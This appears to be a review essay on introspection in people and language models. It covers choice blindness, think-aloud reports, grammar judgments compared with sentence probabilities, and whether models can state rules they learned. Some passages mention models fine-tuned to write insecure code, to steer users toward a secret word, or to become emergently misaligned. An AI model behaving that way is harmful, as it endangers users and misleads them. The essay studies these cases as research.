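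Some of the reasons people gave could only apply to the woman they had turned down, such as her dark hair when they had picked a blonde. These are clear cases of confabulation. Other reasons could only apply to the woman they had picked, such as a smile missing from the photograph in their hand, so people had retained something about their original choice. Raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices.

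*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to take up Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but no research programme was continuing. In choice blindness studies, people's explanations for choices they made sound like their explanations for choices they were misled into thinking they had made. This similarity doesn't show that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too, as the most radical interpretation holds, because a true explanation and an invented one can be equally confident and detailed.

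Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that asking "why did you choose it?" was part of the problem, because a person holding a photograph can answer by describing what is in front of her. They repeated the trick with 30 students, but after one of the three swapped choices they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer never asked why, and instead asked the student to recall the moment when the pictures appeared and describe what happened next, such as what she looked at first and how she knew she had decided.

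Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps that followed an interview and 33 per cent of the others, even though the interview should have given them time to forget the face. However, they noticed only 32 per cent of the swaps after an interview as soon as they turned over the photograph, compared with 10 per cent of the others. They reported the other swaps they detected during later questioning, in some cases only after the experimenter had revealed the trick. There were only about 25 interviews, and the interviewer knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues respond that the interviewer said nothing about the faces, which they could check in the recordings.

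Someone who detects the swap has remembered a face but may still be wrong about why she preferred it. There is some evidence that the students also described accurately how they chose. Those who described an immediate choice had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those who described having trouble had taken 4.5. Several also said they mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper, which is much harder to verify. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking claims about where people looked against recordings of their eye movements.

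### Thinking aloud

A person multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "seven forty-fives are 315", then "plus 450" and finally "765". Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that remarks like these are much better evidence of how she got the answer than a later explanation, because she is putting into words what she already has in mind.

Their argument depends on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, which the person has just been paying attention to. While she works on the multiplication, 315 is one of them, so she can say it without working anything out. A moment later other numbers replace it. Part of what she attended to may reach long-term memory, but retrieving it takes effort and she may confuse it with something similar.

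Asking her to explain herself changes the task. She may have to find reasons that never crossed her mind while she was calculating, and looking for them can alter how she goes on. Ericsson and Simon predicted that simply thinking aloud would slow people down a little without changing how they solve the problem. It doesn't capture everything, since people may leave out images that are hard to put into words or fall silent when the task gets demanding. (A language model's chain of thought looks similar, but whether it works the same way is a separate question.)

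Under the model, people also cannot report steps that never pass through short-term memory, however soon someone asks. An adult who adds 3 and 4, for example, retrieves 7 directly from memory and has no intermediate step to describe. With practice, more and more processes become faster and their steps stop passing through short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon used this to answer Nisbett and Wilson. In their view, participants gave wrong reasons because they were asked about things they had never attended to, so they had to guess. Readers of the Updike scene even had to say how they would have reacted to a different version, which they could not have answered from memory.

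This explains the stocking study well if shoppers were thinking about the fabric and not about where the stockings lay. It fits Maier's puzzle less easily, because people must have seen the cord start to move. They may have noticed it without realizing that it gave them the idea. Thinking aloud can reveal what someone thought and in what order, but she may have no sense of what connected one thought to the next.

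### People who knew how they had chosen

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions that people make by deliberately weighing things up. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers used a computer model to work out the real weights from the choices. If someone kept taking the larger home despite worse traffic, for example, size must have counted for more than traffic.

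The weights people reported closely matched their real ones in two studies of homes, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. The correlation was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the participants in the housing studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without participants who used only one attribute, the three correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

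People were less accurate about their method of choosing, such as whether they had considered every attribute or taken a shortcut. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but still did better, with correlations higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

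A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected a far lower correlation. Their average prediction for the housing task was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

People's advantage over observers is good evidence that they had private information, but they may not have got it by observing their choices as they made them. Someone who has always hated traffic noise could report that it counted heavily in their choices without remembering any of them. Morris and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether observers did better when their background was similar to the chooser's, and found that they didn't. But even a very similar observer can't know another person's particular dislikes.

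The task was also unusually favourable to accurate reports. The experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every influence they asked about was something that participants knew they were supposed to consider. Nothing in the study worked like the position of the stockings. This is probably why the results look so different from Nisbett and Wilson's, and both can be right. (Researchers have since asked language models to report attribute weights in much the same way.)

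It is less clear how far the good results extend to important decisions outside the laboratory. Cash (2021) found surprisingly low correlations between the weights people stated when choosing schools and the weights their choices revealed. Carlson (2023) found that people reported their own motives more accurately than observers could infer them, but that those whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others.

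### When a report is more likely to be right

It helps to ask people soon after they act, because they forget what they attended to and fill the gaps with what usually happens. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed, and Ericsson and Simon agree on this point. Petitmengin's interviews suggest that a delay matters less if the interviewer first helps the person recall the specific occasion. Ericsson and Simon also recommend asking about a specific event. They describe a study in which researchers asked combat pilots to think of one occasion when they had felt disoriented, and then describe what they had seen, heard or felt just before it.

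A report given soon after the act is still of little use if the person was never aware of what she is asked to report. She can report the attributes she was comparing, or the numbers in a calculation, much better than the order in which she looked at things. She may also have been aware of something without noticing that it influenced her.

The right question is harder to choose, because a question that helps people remember can also give them the answer. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, participants said whatever words came to mind, and when the experimenter murmured "uh-huh" after every plural noun, they began to say more of them. Early researchers reported that people hadn't noticed the connection, but later ones questioned participants at length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of it. Nisbett and Wilson replied that the questioning may have suggested the connection,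 and that it was easy to guess in such a bare setting. In another experiment, which disguised the connection, researchers found no awareness even after extensive questioning.

Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion favours prompting people, since an open question may miss something they know. But Ericsson and Simon warn that a prompt can also suggest the answer. Someone who mentions a subgoal while freely describing how she solved a problem probably had it, but if she only says yes when asked whether she used it, she may just be agreeing that it sounds sensible. A good interviewer therefore starts with open questions, asks specific ones later, and checks the answers against behaviour.

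Repeating a task makes its steps automatic and harder to report, whereas studying the proper way to do it gives people words for what they do. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are taught explicitly which signs should count in a diagnosis or a valuation, and in almost all the studies that Nisbett and Wilson considered, their reports matched their real judgments at least to some extent. But Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were repeating what they had been taught. They proposed asking a stockbroker how the broker at the next desk weighs the same information. If his answer about his colleague predicts his own decisions as well as his account of himself does, then that account adds no information about how he decides.

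By these standards, a native speaker has almost no chance of reporting how she forms plurals. She chooses between the s and z sounds in a fraction of a second, while thinking about what she wants to say, and she has been practising since early childhood. Asking her sooner or more tactfully wouldn't help much.

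## Do models' judgments about grammar match the grammar they use?

Labov could find out whether a Philadelphian used *anymore* to mean "nowadays" by asking her or by recording her, and the two methods sometimes gave different results. Researchers can likewise ask a language model which of two sentences is better English, or check which one it is more likely to write. The second method is much easier with a model than with a person, because researchers can calculate the probability of any sentence from the model's next-token probabilities instead of waiting for the sentence to come up in conversation.

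Hu and Levy (2023) began the systematic comparison of these methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They pointed out that a model asked about a sentence has to both apply its grammar to the sentence and report the result.

### Two ways to measure a preference

One of Hu and Levy's examples is the pair "Every child has studied" (S1) and "Every child have studied" (S2). The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. These two sentences begin alike, so the difference comes mostly from how likely the model is to continue "Every child" with *has* or with *have*. The products are tiny, so researchers use logarithms:

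direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

Suppose a model gives S1 a probability of 2 in a billion and S2 a probability of 1 in 10 billion. S1 is then 20 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the direct preference is 3. A negative number would mean that S2 is more likely. Futrell (2026) gives a real example from GPT-2, a small early model. GPT-2 gave "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a direct preference of about 1.2.

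To measure the stated preference, researchers show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, ask which is better English, and record how likely it is to answer "1" or "2". Models may lean towards one position whatever the sentences are, so researchers ask again with the order reversed and average the results. Suppose the model gives S1 an 80 per cent chance when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The odds in favour of S1 are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 1.4 and 0.4, and the stated preference is their average, 0.9.

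Both methods favour S1 here. The two numbers need not be equal, but if a model's answers draw on the same information as its probabilities, sentence pairs with a large direct preference should tend to have a large stated preference too.

Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on 735 minimal pairs, along with simpler tasks such as predicting the last word of a sentence. The models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than their answers to questions. When asked about grammar, models did better comparing two sentences than judging one alone. Their answers also matched their probabilities less closely as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model that answers a question about grammar wrongly may still have the relevant grammatical knowledge.

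### A dispute over eighty sentences

In the same year, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada had drawn the opposite lesson from such answers. They asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes whether or not it was, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

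Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this also tested the models' understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct". They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The grammatical version was more probable almost every time, except in sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the one about the mouse, the cat and the dog, on which people scored only 47 per cent. The more improbable a sentence was for a model compared with its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models tested.

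Hu and colleagues also questioned how Dentella and colleagues had labelled the sentences. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of their human participants accepted it. The task also differed slightly, because people pressed one of two keys while the models' replies were unrestricted. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the question that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

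The two older models still did little better than guessing. Dentella and colleagues were therefore right that some models answered badly, but those answers were a poor guide to the grammar reflected in the models' probabilities.

### When does asking work?

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children. Infants look towards a named object months before they can say its name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such extra requirements "task demands". For a model, they include interpreting the question and giving the answer in the right form.

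Hu and Frank predicted that these demands would hurt weaker models most. They compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability, in models of different sizes and at different stages of training. For grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences in the easier test, and asked it which sentence was more correct in the harder one. The gap between the two results was smaller in models that were larger or had trained for longer, as it was in tests of word prediction and reasoning. A small model's poor answers are therefore weaker evidence about its grammar than a large model's.

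In some newer models the gap has reversed. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied how emphasis fits a context. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and tested 17 models, marking the emphasis with capitals, bold, italics or underlining. Every model's probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance. But the largest Gemma 4 model, from Google, did far better when asked to choose between the sentences, getting up to 95 per cent right.

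Pasternak suspected that models rarely write a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so both sentences in a pair are unlikely and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. A model that is asked to choose only has to read the emphasis. To test this, Pasternak replaced the bold and capitals with random strings, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell further for comparing probabilities. The number of cases in which asking the model was clearly better rose from five to twelve.

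So a model's answers can reveal knowledge that is hard to see in its probabilities, but this does not show that those answers describe the grammar it uses when it writes.

### Does a model describe itself better than its near-twins?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Most commercial developers do not release the probabilities that the direct measurement needs. They took 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection covering 67 types of grammatical contrast, and 378 pairs from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, keeping only those in which the sentences differed by one word. They phrased the question in eight ways.

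Models scored well by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion weights did better on probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Two accurate methods can still have a low kappa. If each were right on 900 pairs out of 1,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 820 pairs. With the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agree on 865 pairs and share only about 33 of the 100 mistakes each one makes. If a model's answers came from the grammar in its probabilities, we would expect the two methods to make mostly the same mistakes.

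A model's answers might still fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. Song and colleagues measured how closely model A's stated preferences matched model B's direct preferences for every combination of A and B, including each model paired with itself. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed.

If a model's judgments matched its own probabilities better than another model's, that would not be enough to show privileged access. A Philadelphian's opinions about English probably match her own speech better than they match a Glaswegian's, because her opinions and her speech both come from the English she grew up with. But they might match her neighbour's speech just as well. Similarly, a model's judgments and probabilities both come from its training, and a similar model may have learned nearly the same things. A fair test would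 check whether a model's judgments match its own probabilities better than those of nearly identical models. The OLMo family includsome, because its developers trained the same model more than once from different random starting weights.

Song and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors:

match between A's answers and B's probabilities = baseline + b × similarity of A and B + adjustment for how A and B are related

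Similarity means the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The last term indicates whether a model is paired with itself, a near-twin, a version of itself that had different final training, another model in its family, or an unrelated model. Privileged access would show up as a bonus for a model paired with itself, beyond what similarity predicts.

The models showed no such bonus. More similar models predicted each other better (b = 0.10), but near-twins did not differ significantly from the model itself. Less closely related models matched slightly better than their similarity would suggest. It would be odd if models had worse access to themselves than to other models, so this may only mean that the effect of similarity is not linear. The result was the same among the largest models alone.

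This result does not seem to be specific to grammar. Song and colleagues ran a second experiment in which models chose between two possible next words, and again no model had an advantage in predicting itself. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words with no correct continuation, so a model could not match its own probabilities just by knowing the right answer.

This is good evidence against strong self-access in these models, but it cannot rule out a weak form. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's judgments and its own grammar use never exceeded 0.25, which left little room for a self-advantage to appear. Only one model family included nearly identical models, and Song and colleagues accept that other models or settings might give a positive result. Binder and colleagues found a self-advantage, but they had trained their models to predict themselves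 and did not control for how similar the models were in other respects.

### Is sentence probability the right standard?

These experiments use a model's probabilities as the ground truth about its grammar, but probability also depends on meaning. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

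Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when the comparison is still legitimate. They treat a sentence as an attempt to express some message, either correctly or with a slip. If both sentences in a pair express the same message, then roughly:

P(S1) = P(message) × P(no slip)

P(S2) = P(message) × P(this slip)

When we subtract one sentence's log probability from the other's, the probability of the message cancels out and only the probability of the slip remains. This works for "Every child has studied" and its partner, but it fails for "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", because the latter is just as likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges", which is a different and more common message.

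Leivada and colleagues had objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, and that if probability measured grammar, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no cut-off should be expected, because a grammatical sentence with a strange message can be less likely than an ungrammatical one with a common message. Tests confirm this. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one Llama model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 78 per cent of BLiMP's matched pairs, but only about 60 per cent of the time when the two sentences came from anywhere in the collection.

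The equations also show a problem for Song and colleagues, because a direct preference depends on how common a slip is as well as on whether it is a slip. People often write *are* after "the key to the cabinets" because a plural noun comes just before the verb. A model could correctly and confidently judge this sentence wrong and still give it a fairly high probability. Its stated preference would then be strong and its direct preference weak, even though it had not misreported any rule. This may account for some of the low correlations in the grammar experiment. It is less of a problem for kappa, which depends only on which sentence each method favours, or for the second experiment, where the question was about likely words.

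Pasternak doubts that either method measures a model's one true grammar. Probabilities measure what a model would write, while a question tests how it interprets someone else's sentence. People can often understand constructions they never use, and a model might likewise rely on partly different knowledge for the two tasks. On this view, weak agreement between the methods would be unsurprising, and neither result would be wrong.

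### Grammar in the activations

Researchers can also look for grammar inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of a text from the model's activations. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tried them on sentences that linguists had written to test particular rules.

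The probes identified grammatical sentences more accurately than the probabilities did. For the Llama model whose probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence about 60 per cent of the time when sentences were unmatched, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time. It was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", which is what we would want from something that detects grammar and not meaning. Across models, the probes' scores correlated only moderately with sentence probability, at 0.47 or less.

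Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tried to separate grammaticality from probability. For each of 25 models, they averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as a probe. They then built some probes from grammatical sentences to which the model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability. A probe that detected probability should have failed when trained this way. In the worst-affected model, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points.

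Li and Kim found that their grammar probes did not perfectly separate grammar from other properties. Eleven per cent also worked on contrasts such as true against false or plausible against implausible, compared with 56 per cent that worked on other grammatical contrasts. Removing the shared part made little difference except in the smallest models.

So a model can contain information about grammaticality that its sentence probabilities do not fully reflect. Its answers to questions about grammar might use that information, in which case Song and colleagues should not have compared them with sentence probabilities. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it writes or answers. A better test would compare a model's answers with its own probe scores and with those of its near-twins, which none of these studies did.

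### Models as linguists

Some questions about grammar go beyond which sentence sounds better. The World Atlas of Language Structures records features of 2,660 languages, such as how they mark plurals. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned the atlas's 192 features into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best of the models they tested, with 37 per cent correct. It would have done at least as well by always choosing the most common answer to each question.

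Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger Wikipedia and more text online. This could mean that models mostly repeat descriptions they have read, or that they learn a language better when there is more of it to read. Arčon and colleagues did not compare the answers with how well the models wrote each language, so their results can't separate these explanations.

Stronger models can analyse language as well as recall descriptions of it. Gašper Beguš and colleagues have asked models to do the work of a linguist, such as diagramming a sentence's structure or finding the sound rules of an invented language. In 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o1, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, did far better than the other models they tried. Researchers now use such skills in their own work. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check a sample of 5,000 of their damaged sentences, and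 it judged about 94 per cent unacceptable.

Hu and Levy had already distinguished this ability from reporting one's own probabilities. A model that finds the rules of an invented language works them out from the examples it is given. It can analyse an English sentence in the same way, or use what it has read in grammar books. Neither method requires information about how the model produces its own sentences, so the analysis would be just as good if another model had written the sentence.

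Cases where a model's own habits depart from standard grammar would help separate its knowledge of grammar from its knowledge of itself. Suppose a model is more likely to write "The key to the cabinets are rusty" than the version with *is*. If asked which is correct, it should choose *is*, which takes only knowledge of English. But it would need some knowledge of itself to answer correctly that it would write *are*.

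## Can a model state a rule that it learned from examples?

Nobody has a complete list of the English rules that a language model follows, so it is hard to check the model's own account of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a small rule of their own and then asking it to state the rule, much as Arthur Reber did with students and strings of letters.

### Which lines contain a lizard?

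Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built ArticulateRules, a collection of these tests. The model reads several dozen five-word lines, each labelled "True" or "False" according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". It then has to label a new line or, in a separate test, state the rule.

Ordinary lines don't fully show which rule a model is using. If "dog" only ever appears in lower case, nobody can tell whether the model would also accept "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore added altered lines, in which "paris" became "parisian" or "cat" became the Spanish "gato". A model that labels these correctly too is probably using the intended rule or something very close to it. Nobody can be certain because, as Quine pointed out, many rules fit the same behaviour. For example, a model that seems to be looking for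 "lizard" might be looking for either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk".

Sherburn and colleagues tested each model on the three rules it applied best. GPT-3 labelled 99 per cent of ordinary lines and 90 per cent of altered lines correctly, but stated the rule correctly only 7 per cent of the time. GPT-4 labelled 100 per cent of ordinary lines and 93 per cent of altered lines correctly, and stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time.

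They then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it could apply ten rules with more than 90 per cent accuracy on both kinds of line. It stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. Further training on correct statements of the other nine rules made little difference, and the model still never gave the right answer for seven of the ten. It often identified the right word but got its role wrong. When the rule was "ends with 'sharp'", one answer was that the line "contains the word 'sharp' and a noun".

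Choosing between two statements should have been easier, but before its training on explanations, the fine-tuned GPT-3 beat guessing on only six of the ten rules. When the rule was that a line does not start with a certain word, it picked the correct statement 8 per cent of the time, so it usually picked the false one.

GPT-4 was trained to follow instructions, while GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, and Sherburn and colleagues think this may explain part of GPT-4's lead. GPT-4's success also may not reflect self-knowledge. The labelled lines were still in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them, as any reader could.

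### Playing well without the rule

More recent models are still worse at stating a rule than at acting on one. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on a text game in which the player must bring the right weapon to defeat a guardian. Accounts of earlier journeys contain the clues. In one task, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a player facing a guardian who is both a ranger and a berserker needs a colossal grey weapon.

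Seven human players beat the strongest model by an average of 13 per cent on playing efficiently and 30 per cent on stating the rule. The models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which are cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. Models that stated rules better also tended to play better, but some played fairly well while stating almost no rules correctly.

Zheng and colleagues found a simpler explanation for some of this apparent tacit rule-learning. On one task, the two models they tested did best when the prompt contained too few accounts to reveal the rule. When the accounts show only a few weapons, a player can often succeed by copying one of them, and the models' scores rose and fell roughly as copying would predict. If a model is copying, it has no rule to report. Shanks and St. John raised the same problem for experiments on people.

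### Finding the right colour

Asking about a rule that the model learned in training is a harder test, because the examples are no longer in the prompt. For the 2026 paper *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to sort numbers, find colours in tables, play a simple board game and solve chess puzzles without writing any reasoning first. They then asked the models to explain their answers and, for every task except chess, to state the rules in a fresh conversation.

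In the table task, the model gets two tables and a pair of Greek letters. Suppose the first table gives α = 9 and β = 4, and the second gives 4 = red, 5 = green and 13 = blue. The correct answer for α and β is green, because 9 − 4 = 5 and 5 is green. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn from examples that it should subtract the smaller number from the larger. Both tables change every time, so it can't memorise the answers.

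The researchers designed this task so they could be fairly sure of one step in the model's computation. A model that reliably finds the right colour in new tables almost certainly works out the difference somehow, so a correct explanation should mention it. The models got better at the task with training, but they did not learn to explain what they were doing.

In the board game, each player moves one piece around a four-by-four grid and can capture the other's piece only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The models learned to play but made up rules, for example that the square between the two pieces must be hot. The researchers also let the models reason in writing before each move and rewarded them for good moves. The models played better but still could not state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept answering that it did not know them.

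Sorting was the exception, since both models could say, though not reliably, that they put the numbers in increasing order. But most people would guess that rule first, and a model explaining its answer could also see the sorted list.

The researchers changed the table task so that the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model often stated this rule correctly, but this was misleading because it had guessed addition about as often before training. Training had taught it to add without making it better at stating the rule.

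These failures may not extend to larger models, or to models with broader training. The models practised each task in a very narrow form, and often did much worse when the task changed slightly. A model that could sort a list might struggle to insert a new number into a sorted list. Such a model may never have learned a general rule that it could put into words. Long training on chess moves also damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about chess, so their bad explanations of particular moves prove little.

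### Models that describe their new habits

Other fine-tuned models have described what they learned quite accurately. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples did not label either option as risky. The researchers later asked one of these models about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

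*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on open models. The risk-taking model described its habit correctly in every answer. A model trained to write insecure code reported doing so in more than 80 per cent of answers. A third model, which had learned to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word, identified the word in between 56 and 72 per cent of its answers.

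Models can also state rules that are more precise than "take risks". In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names. One example might show only that a function turns 19 into 6. After many such examples, the model could often write a definition, such as "divide by 3 and round down".

To check for lucky guesses, they measured how often the model gave the same definition when asked about one of the other functions. It gave the definition much more often for the right function, though it failed to learn some functions at all. When they put examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model did worse. So it probably learned the functions during training, instead of recalling the examples and working out the answer when asked.

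### What does Macbeth want in a condo?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the method that psychologists use to study how people weigh up homes. They invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and each condo had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Macbeth gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and chose the condo with the higher score:

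score = weight 1 × value 1 + weight 2 × value 2 + ... + weight 5 × value 5

Suppose there are just two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −100 for ceiling height, with every value on a scale from 0 to 1. Condo A has an area of 0.8 and a ceiling height of 0.5, so it scores 48 − 50 = −2. Condo B has an area of 0.3 and a ceiling height of 0.1, so it scores 18 − 10 = 8. Macbeth prefers the smaller condo because its ceilings are lower, which nobody would guess from common sense.

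Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They inferred the weights the models were using from new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, were asked to report the same weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The same check exposed the guesses about addition, but here it rules out guessing as an explanation.

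Training also improved the models' reports. After fine-tuning on correct reports for half the characters, the models reported the weights for the other half with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75, a little below what people achieved in Morris and colleagues' studies of homes.

This practice also helped with characters that the models had never trained on. The models had to infer what Jean Valjean, for example, would want in a cereal, and then report how they had weighted its attributes. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This gain is harder to interpret because the preferences were not random, so common sense may have shaped both the choices and the reports. The training may partly have taught the models how to express common-sense preferences on a scale from −100 to 100.

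These results don't establish privileged access, because an outsider who sees the model's choices can calculate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. But the models could not see their choices when they reported the weights, so their reports must have come from changes that training had made inside them.

### Knowing a habit or playing a character

A model's correct report of a habit might not depend on the habit at all. A reader commenting on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suggests that a model trained on risky choices may come to speak as a risk-taker, a familiar type of person who would naturally call himself risk-seeking. But no familiar type of person turns symbols into numbers and subtracts them, so a model could learn to do this without changing how it describes itself.

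The model's activations provide some evidence for this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make either risky or safe choices. They found that the training had much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. The top ten words that the vector for safe choices made more likely included "cautious" and "lowering". Training seems to have pushed the model towards a general idea of caution that it already had, which changed both its choices and how it described itself.

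Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector also worked for insecure code and the secret-word game. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost entirely different, which is evidence against the models having a general ability to observe their own habits. Bozoukov's team suggests that the models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each task.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the steering result. If changing the activations is enough to change the report, the model may be partly introspecting. But the result also fits the explanation that the model is playing a role. An actor playing a gambler would bet heavily and say he loves risk, and he would not need to observe his own bets to say it.

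Models' ordinary self-descriptions seem to depend heavily on a general picture of AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed models the exact questions from various behavioural tests and asked how they would behave. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' real behaviour. When the models answered for "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

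Fine-tuning can move a model's self-description away from that general picture. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them harmful. When further training improved their behaviour, their self-descriptions improved too. The models may have been reporting their own dispositions, but the results would look the same if each round of training had simply given them a new character to play.

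The persona explanation works less well for Macbeth's condo, because his five random weights do not match any familiar type of person. Training may instead have taught the model separately how to choose and what to say about its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. The student who learned the plural rule from a textbook was in a similar position.

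A model with this sort of memorised self-knowledge could be right about habits covered by its training but wrong about its behaviour in a new situation. Betley et al. and Plunkett et al. both said their experiments could not rule out this kind of memorisation.

### Why some preferences become reportable

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for the connection between choices and reports. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged, to teach Qwen3 models random preferences for 100 characters. The training data contained choices but no reports.

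The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices before it could describe its preferences. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. By step 3,000 these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer also learned to make good choices, but their reports did not become accurate. Size may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b could not explain the table task.

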